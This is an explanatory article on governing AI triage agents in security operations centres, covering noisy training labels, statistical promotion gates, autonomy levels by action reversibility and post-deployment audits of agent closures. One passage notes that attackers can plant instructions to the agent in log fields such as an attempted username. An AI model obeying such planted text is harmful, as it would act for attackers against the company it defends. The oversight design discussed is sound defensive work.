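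The instructions Chen and colleagues give the model add some protection. A recommendation to dismiss an alert must come with a chain of evidence that rules out the risk, and any lesson about activity that is usually safe must specify when it does not apply, so "Analysts always close these" would not be enough. The model can still write a convincing chain of evidence for a bad habit, so someone should check whether the stated reasons are true.

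The organisation must also decide whose standard the agent should follow. Chen and colleagues want to combine individual analysts' standards into one for the whole organisation, but they also cite interviews that revealed disagreements between SOC managers and analysts. Merging past decisions with an algorithm settles such disagreements without anyone discussing them. Where the difference matters, the person responsible for the SOC should choose the standard and have the conflicting cases relabelled before training.

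Consistency also doesn't show that a decision was right. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) studies a method that uses experts' decisions as labels where the experts are consistent and observed outcomes elsewhere. The paper's simulations include experts who share a bias, and training data in which outcomes exist only for the cases people screened in. The method gave the best results in every simulation except the one that represents its failure mode. If a SOC team dismissed the same malware every time, as two of the analysts in Eindhoven did with Dridex, the method would treat those missed attacks as correctly labeled examples.

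### Cleaning the training data

The remedies differ in what they require. Weighting decisions by each analyst's reliability, for instance, requires a way to measure reliability. If analysts judge a yes-or-no case independently and one is right with probability a, a standard weight for that analyst's verdict is:

ln(a / (1 − a))

An analyst who is right 95 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.9, and one who is right 70 percent of the time gets 0.85, so the first would outvote three analysts like the second. The company should estimate each analyst's accuracy (a) from planted attacks or expert-reviewed cases, because scoring analysts by how often they agree with colleagues would penalise anyone who notices an attack that everyone else misses. Seniority is a doubtful substitute, because Moosmann and colleagues found that neither expertise nor self-confidence reflected how accurately analysts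 explained their verdicts, although the accuracy of an explanation is not the same as the accuracy of the verdict.

Noise-robust training can correct for known error rates. Let α be the probability that an analyst closes an alert that deserved escalation, β the probability that an analyst escalates one that did not, and r the share of alerts that analysts escalated. The share t that deserved escalation satisfies r = (1 − α)t + β(1 − t), which gives:

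t = (r − β) / (1 − α − β)

If analysts wrongly close 40 percent of the alerts that deserve escalation (α), wrongly escalate 1 percent of those that don't (β), and escalate 8 percent of all alerts, then about 12 percent deserved it. An algorithm can apply the same correction while it learns. The correction fails when α + β = 1, because the decisions then contain no information about which alerts deserved escalation. This happens when the whole team always closes alerts for a particular attack, since α is then 1, β is 0, and the correction divides zero by zero.

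*Differential Training* (Xu, Li and Deng, 2021) tests a different way to reduce label noise, using Android malware. The method compares how two copies of a neural network behave during training and flags samples whose labels look wrong. Although this is security data, files get wrong labels for different reasons than alerts do, so the results may not carry over to alerts closed by a tired analyst.

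Bulk closures are easy to find, because one person closes many tickets in the same second, but most of them were probably correct, so excluding them can distort the escalation rate. If analysts closed 900 of 1,000 alerts in bulk and escalated 30 of the 100 they read, the rate is 3 percent with the bulk closures and 30 percent without them. An agent trained on the second figure will escalate far too much if the analysts had good reason to skip the 900. The company could instead count a batch as a single decision, or keep it out of training until somebody has investigated a random sample from it. Sophos's AACT, by contrast, treats every alert left out of an investigation as benign.

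Written rules can override a habit that the data cannot correct. For example, the company might require that every alert about stored credentials on a payment server go to an analyst, regardless of how earlier ones were handled. Separate software should enforce such a rule by checking the agent's verdict, because a language model may not follow instructions reliably. Each rule also needs an owner and a review date, as the exclusions in SigmaHQ suggest.

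The published evidence for these remedies on security data is thin:

| Remedy | Mistakes it can correct | Where it fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random investigation of closed alerts | Selective labels, the agent's own wrong closures | Attacks the investigator doesn't recognise | Chen and colleagues describe it but did not test it in operation |
| Weighting by reliability | Decisions by careless analysts | Mistakes the whole team shares | No published test on triage decisions known |
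| Noise-robust training | Mistakes at a known rate | Consistent mistakes | Xu, Li and Deng tested one method on malware |
| Excluding bulk closures | Decisions nobody really made | Removes many correct closures | No published test on triage decisions known |
| Written rules | Shared or outdated habits that somebody has noticed | Habits nobody has noticed | SigmaHQ's history shows how rarely maintainers withdraw exclusions |
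| Separate codes for agent-made labels | The agent learning from itself | Analysts who copied the agent's verdict | Recommended for health data |

Improving the human decisions may help more than any of these corrections. In the Eindhoven experiment, analysts who followed a structured investigation process missed fewer attacks than the control group. A company could introduce such a process a few months before it starts recording decisions for the agent, and give decisions from those months more weight than older ones.

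The company can also measure how much a doubtful part of the history affects the agent by training it twice, once with that part and once without, and testing both versions on the same planted attacks and expert-reviewed cases. Suppose the doubtful part consists of alerts that were closed in bulk. If the version trained without those closures catches 36 of 40 planted attacks and the other catches 24, the company has good reason to leave the closures out, even if that sends analysts 300 more alerts a day.

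## Deciding when the agent may act

A promotion gate is the set of conditions an agent must meet before it may act on a given class of cases. Suppose a company wants its agent to start closing some alerts by itself. With invented entries, the gate might look like this:

| Part of the gate | Entry |
|---|---|
| Class of case | Unusual sign-ins by permanent staff, except administrators and payroll |
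| Action | Close the alert, and nothing else |
| Evidence | No misses among 300 independent threats, real or planted, in a silent shadow |
| Approver | The SOC manager, by name and title |
| Expiry | After six months, or as soon as the model changes |

The first two rows are narrow because a good record on sign-in alerts is little evidence of how the agent handles stored credentials, and no evidence that it would isolate the right laptop. The approver should be someone accountable for both the intrusions the agent lets through and the hours analysts spend if it never gets permission. Without an expiry date, the permission would probably last until somebody remembered it, like the old exclusions in SigmaHQ's detection rules. AWS's enforce mode lets customers define categories and risk profiles, which covers the first two rows, but they have to fill in the evidence themselves.

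### A vendor's 90 percent rule

UnderDefense, which sells security monitoring and a triage agent, advises companies in *The Complete AI SOC Implementation Guide* (2026) to keep the agent in shadow mode until it has agreed with human decisions more than 90 percent of the time over 30 to 60 days. UnderDefense says the plan draws on two existing frameworks and on experience in hundreds of environments. The guide doesn't show how either number follows from these sources, so the rule is a convention rather than a research finding.

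Others already repeat the rule as general advice. In *Agentic SOC in 2026*, a post on a site for software developers, Prasetya credits UnderDefense and improves the rule by applying it to each alert class separately. He also recommends measuring the share of real threats the agent closed, which an agreement rate can hide.

A queue that receives 100 alerts a day, 2 percent of them threats, produces 3,000 alerts and 60 threats in 30 days. If the analysts judge every alert correctly, an agent that closes everything, including all 60 threats, agrees with them 98 percent of the time and passes a 90 percent agreement test. UnderDefense's own figures suggest that 90 percent is a low threshold. Its *Deploying an AI SOC* (2026) reports that the company's system closes more than 95 percent of items as false positives. If analysts would close the same items, an agent that closed every item unread would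 also pass.

UnderDefense does not always apply the rule as written. UnderDefense (2026) describes a customer trial in which the agent agreed with the customer's analysts on 99.3 percent of 12,000 investigations in two weeks, less than half the guide's minimum period. They disagreed on the other 84. If about 5 percent of the 12,000 needed escalation, and all 84 disagreements were threats the agent closed, it missed 14 percent of them. If all 84 were unnecessary escalations, it missed none that the analysts caught. Counting the disagreements in each direction would show which of these happened, whereas a longer trial would not.

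### What a trial without misses can prove

Suppose the company has a reference standard and finds that the agent caught every threat in the trial. If the agent's true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all n threats is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In the queue of 100 alerts a day, the bound falls slowly:

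| Threats, all caught | Alerts needed | Days | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 2.5 | 45% |
| 60 | 3,000 | 30 | 5% |
| 150 | 7,500 | 75 | 2% |
| 300 | 15,000 | 150 | 1% |

So an agent that misses one threat in twenty could still have a perfect 30-day trial. The first row matches the REFINE test by Chen and colleagues, in which the agent caught all of the only five later threats of one type. The shortcut 3/n would give 60 percent here instead of 45, because it works only for larger samples. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, limits it to samples of more than 30.

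Drug safety specialists use the same bound when a trial produces no cases of a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age group. For a SOC, the subgroups are alert classes. If only 20 of the 300 threats involved stored credentials, the bound for that class is 14 percent, even though the overall bound is much lower.

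The company can also choose a different confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for small medical studies. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 in the formula gives a 99 percent bound, and keeping that bound below 1 percent takes 459 threats instead of about 300.

A gate that allows no misses will also reject many good agents. An agent with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of catching all 300 threats. The company could allow one miss and still bound the rate at 1 percent, but it would then need 473 threats, or 628 if it allowed two misses. It must choose a plan before the trial, because otherwise it could extend the trial after every miss until the agent passes.

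The calculation assumes that the company counts independent attacks rather than alerts, that those attacks resemble the ones the agent will meet later, and that somebody would have noticed a miss. When a study records no harm, the guide to adverse effects advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If nobody investigated the alerts that both the agent and the analyst closed, some misses may have gone unrecorded.

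Planted attacks can shorten the wait. With eight planted attacks a day on top of the two real threats, the company reaches 300 threats in 30 days. But the bound then mostly describes the kinds of attack somebody thought to plant.

Repeating a test shows how consistently the agent handles the same case. UnderDefense's deployment guide recommends running each test case 5 to 15 times because a language model may give different answers to the same input. If the agent misses a particular attack on one run in five, it has an 80 percent chance of passing a single test, 33 percent of passing five in a row and about 4 percent of passing fifteen. Repeated runs are good evidence about that attack, but testing ten attacks fifteen times each still covers only ten attacks.

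### Checking until the agent passes

The same guide says that a phase should end when its metric holds steady, never just because time has passed. This rule keeps a company from promoting a bad agent just to follow the project plan. But a company that keeps checking the metric and stops at the first good result gives the agent many chances to pass by luck.

Suppose the agent's true miss rate is 5 percent, and the company promotes it after any calendar month in which it catches all 60 threats. The chance that it passes in any one month is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent. If the company discards each failed month and tries again, the chance that the agent passes at least once rises to about 25 percent within six months and 43 percent within a year, even though the agent has not improved. If it passes in the sixth month and the company reports only that month, the report leaves out about 15 misses among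 the 300 threats of the previous five months.

A sequential test allows the company to look at the results as often as it likes. Abraham Wald developed tests of this kind in the 1940s. The company first chooses a good miss rate, say 1 percent, and an unacceptable one, say 5 percent. After each threat, it calculates how much better the first rate explains all the results so far:

R = (probability of the results if the miss rate is 1%) / (probability if it is 5%)

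R starts at 1. Each caught threat multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each missed threat multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The company promotes the agent if R reaches 20. If the true miss rate is 5 percent or more, the chance that R ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the company recalculates R after every case for years.

An agent that misses nothing passes after 73 threats, which takes about 37 days in this queue. A fixed trial that bounds the miss rate at 5 percent needs about 60 threats, so being able to check the results at any time adds about a week. Each miss means the agent needs about 39 more catches to pass. The company can also stop early if R falls very low, for example after several misses in the first week, and send the agent back for repair.

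A repaired agent starts again with R = 1, so repeated repairs raise the chance that a bad version will pass. If the company tests five bad versions in turn, each has up to a 5 percent chance of passing. To keep the total risk at 5 percent, the company could require R = 100 for each of the five, which takes 112 catches without a miss. The method also treats the threats as independent and the miss rate as constant, so it doesn't account for an agent that gets worse halfway through the trial.

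### Permission for one action at a time

A strong trial result justifies autonomy only for the action the company tested. Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix, a framework for heads of security teams, therefore sets a separate level of autonomy for each kind of action. The matrix is a table in which each row covers one workflow and lists its autonomy levels, the person accountable for the agent's actions, the point at which someone approves or reverses them, the harm that remains possible, and the events and date that reopen the decision.

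At level 2, the agent acts only after a person approves. At level 3, it acts within set limits while a person handles exceptions, and at level 4 it acts alone while a person audits afterwards. Zeltser sorts the actions by how hard a mistake is to undo:

| Kind of action | Example | If the agent gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search the logs | Nothing changes, though wide access can expose data |
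| Write | Isolate a laptop, disable an account | The agent can reverse it once somebody notices |
| Send | Email a customer | Nobody can unsend the message |
| Spend | Use up a cloud budget | The money may be gone before anyone looks |
| Delete | Purge a mailbox, stop a running program | Only a saved copy or a rebuild brings it back, if anything does |

The company classes a change as a Write if the agent could restore everything it changed, in the same system and without a saved copy. Otherwise, the change is a Delete. Stopping a program counts as a Delete because it destroys the contents of the program's memory, which may be the only evidence of an attack. If one action falls into several classes, the strictest level applies.

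The other consideration is reach, or how much damage a wrong action could do. Zeltser advises companies to require approval whenever damage could spread faster than somebody can undo it. His sample row for isolating machines begins at level 2. If its isolations are accurate for a quarter, the agent can move to level 3, where it may isolate up to five workstations per incident when a detection has high confidence. Isolating servers or larger groups still requires approval. Two false isolations in a quarter return the agent to level 2.

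Zeltser says these values are invented, and the 3/n calculation shows why a company shouldn't copy them. Even if the agent isolated 20 machines in the quarter without a mistake, up to 14 percent of its isolations could be wrong in the long run. Two false isolations out of ten are a serious failure, but two out of a thousand may be a lower error rate than the analysts'. The limit of five workstations keeps the damage small even if the company has overestimated the agent.

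UnderDefense's *Human in the Loop SOC Design* (2026) also sorts actions by reversibility, but it classes isolating a machine and disabling an account as irreversible, so they always need approval. The agent can reconnect an isolated payment server within seconds, but the shop can't recover the sales it lost in the meantime. Zeltser's scheme counts that loss under reach rather than reversibility, so isolating a laptop and isolating a payment server can have different levels. UnderDefense's tier is simpler and safer, but it makes the agent wait for a person even to isolate a spare laptop at night. UnderDefense is inconsistent about this, since its implementation guide allows the agent to revoke credentials automatically for approved low-risk threats.

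Closing an alert fits poorly into either scheme. Nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert, so it stays closed, even though anyone can reopen the ticket. A company that ranks actions only by reversibility may treat closure as an easily reversible Write, grant it first and check it least, although a wrong closure can hide an intrusion. Letting the agent close alerts requires the evidence about missed threats described above and continued checks of closed alerts.

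Software outside the model has to enforce the permissions in the table, as with written triage rules. UnderDefense puts the check in code that runs before each action and can block it. The check matters even for an agent with a perfect record, because attackers write some of the text it reads. Prasetya points out that an attacker can put instructions to the agent into a log field such as an attempted username. A trial on ordinary alerts gives little evidence of how the agent would respond to such instructions.

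Riley Ceder of Military Times reports that a governance board within US Army Cyber Command decides which tasks agents may perform without human intervention. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that all work currently has a human in the loop. Each agent has the same work role as a human, and the AI teams check in with the human team daily. Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. That speed explains the interest in granting more autonomy, but a faulty agent could also make months' worth of mistakes between board meetings. Ceder doesn't say what evidence the board requires.

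Aaron Bugal, Sophos's field chief information security officer for Asia-Pacific and Japan, told PCQuest that autonomous functions already review, resolve and close more than half of the cases in the company's managed service. He advises companies to review an autonomous system's decisions especially closely in the first 90 to 180 days, by checking whether the verdicts and actions in completed investigations were right.

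Bugal offers no data for that period either, but the period is long enough to be informative. In the queue with two threats a day, a full review that found no misses would bound the miss rate at about 1.7 percent after 90 days and 0.8 percent after 180. The review would have to include the alerts the system closed. Because the system is already acting during this period, the review limits how long a mistake goes unnoticed but doesn't prevent the mistake.

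### What waiting costs

Until the agent has permission to act, real attacks continue until an analyst responds. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* quotes Chris Corde, SentinelOne's chief product officer, who argues that human response slows down on nights and weekends while attacks do not. He says the company's agent investigated more than 5,000 critical alerts across its customers in a single weekend, each within minutes. SentinelOne sells the agent, and the figure doesn't show how many alerts were real attacks or how many verdicts were right. Still, an attacker who gets in on Friday evening benefits if nobody looks until Monday.

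How much the delay matters depends on the action. Suppose the agent may isolate laptops but every alert still goes to an analyst. If the agent fails to isolate a compromised laptop, the company is no worse off than before. The new risk is that it isolates harmless ones. Let B be the harm from a needless isolation and S the harm the agent prevents by acting before an analyst could. The share of justified isolations then has to exceed B / (B + S). This is the threshold for isolating the accountant's laptop, with S in place of the harm from a missed threat.

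During the day, an analyst may respond in ten minutes, so isolating a laptop immediately prevents little harm. If S equals B, more than half of the isolations have to be justified. At three in the morning, the next analyst may be six hours away. If S is then 20 times B, only about 5 percent have to be justified. With these invented figures, a company could reasonably let the agent isolate laptops at night months before allowing it to do so during the day. Bugal describes a similar compromise, in which the system takes a reversible precaution, such as preventing a user from opening further sessions, while analysts investigate.

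For closures, waiting mostly takes up analysts' time. Extending the trial from 30 to 150 days lowers the bound on the miss rate from 5 to 1 percent, but analysts have to triage another 12,000 alerts, which takes about 2,000 hours at ten minutes each. If the company promotes the agent on day 30 and the true miss rate is 5 percent, the agent will close about 12 of the 240 threats that arrive in those four months. It will probably close fewer, and tired analysts would have missed some of the 12 too. A company might accept that risk to save 2,000 hours on alerts about test machines, but it probably shouldn't for alerts about the payment system. Planting attacks there would provide the evidence sooner and with less work.

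### After promotion

A company can start by letting the agent act on a small part of the queue. UnderDefense (2026) recommends this approach for new detection rules, with each rule deployed to one customer and its false-positive rate measured for 72 hours before it is released to the rest. Three days is long enough to discover that a rule floods analysts with false alarms, but far too short to estimate how many threats an agent misses. If six threats appeared in that time and the agent caught them all, its miss rate could still be as high as 39 percent. The company might instead let the agent close a random tenth of sign-in alerts for a month while analysts handle the others, then compare the two groups.

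The company needs a way to reverse the agent's actions before the agent takes its first one. For an isolated laptop, this means a reconnect button that the helpdesk knows how to find. The company also needs a list of every alert the agent closed, with the agent version that closed it and the stored evidence. If somebody discovers a missed attack, analysts can reopen all the alerts that the same version closed for the same reason. Prasetya also recommends a switch that immediately returns the agent to advisory mode.

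To keep checking the closures, the company can send analysts a random 5 percent of the alerts the agent would have closed, without showing its verdict. This audits the agent and provides fresh human decisions, which this class of alerts would otherwise no longer get. In the queue of 100 alerts a day, the checks take less than an hour of work, but they are slow to reveal a problem. If the miss rate suddenly rises to 30 percent, the agent wrongly closes about 0.6 threats a day, and a 5 percent sample will include one of them about every 33 days. Planting two attacks a day would reveal the same fault in about two days.

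Agreement with human analysts is a poor warning signal at this stage, as it was when deciding whether to let the agent act. UnderDefense's implementation guide sets a target of more than 90 percent accuracy against expert judgement and treats a figure below 85 percent after 90 days as a warning sign. If 2 percent of alerts are threats, an agent that had caught every threat could start closing them all and lose only two percentage points of accuracy. A fall from 92 to 90 percent would not trigger the warning.

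The company can watch for some signs of drift, a gradual change in the alerts or in how well the agent handles them, without human verdicts. It can track the share of alerts the agent closes, the agent's average confidence, how many of its searches return nothing, and how many alerts involve programs it has not seen before. New software made REFINE's credentials skill less accurate, and a count of unfamiliar programs would have given an early sign of the problem. If the agent normally closes 90 percent of sign-in alerts and closes 97 percent this week, someone should find out why before the next audit. The cause may be harmless, such as a detection rule that has started producing more false alarms.

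A new model raises a harder problem, because the old evidence came from a different agent. According to Security Point Break's *Microsoft Reveals Production Metrics for Defender's AI Hunter* (2026), Microsoft has published 120 days of operating data on its Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, which found attack activity that existing alerts missed. The results come from Microsoft's own environment and data, and if Microsoft changed the underlying model, they would no longer describe the agent its customers run. Zeltser considers a significant model change a reason to reopen the decision, and advises companies to ask vendors whether customers will be told about one.

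If the vendor replaces the model every two months, a 150-day trial never finishes. The company then needs a collection of planted attacks and expert-reviewed cases that it can replay within a day whenever the model changes. The new version can also run beside the old one for a few weeks without acting, while experts focus on the alerts where the two disagree and a sample of the rest. The replay can't show that the agent handles this month's attacks, so the company has to keep adding recent cases.

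Under Zeltser's scheme, a permission above level 2 drops to level 2 on its expiry date, and a person has to approve each action until the accountable person renews the permission. The extra work is intentional, since it pushes somebody to look at the record. But approvals given after seeing the agent's proposal are weak evidence for a renewal. If the company has real doubts about the agent, it should return at least part of the queue to silent shadow mode, where people decide without seeing the agent's proposals.

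Withdrawing the agent's permission requires analysts who can take over. If the agent was closing 95 alerts a day, returning them all to people adds about 16 hours of work each day, or two full shifts. A company that cut two positions because the agent saved that time may be unable to withdraw the permission, whatever the audits show. Even if it kept the positions, the analysts in them may not have triaged a sign-in alert for a year. Zeltser suggests asking when staff last did the work without the AI. The random alerts that analysts still receive help them keep some of that skill, and a planned week each year without the agent would show whether the team can still handle the whole queue.
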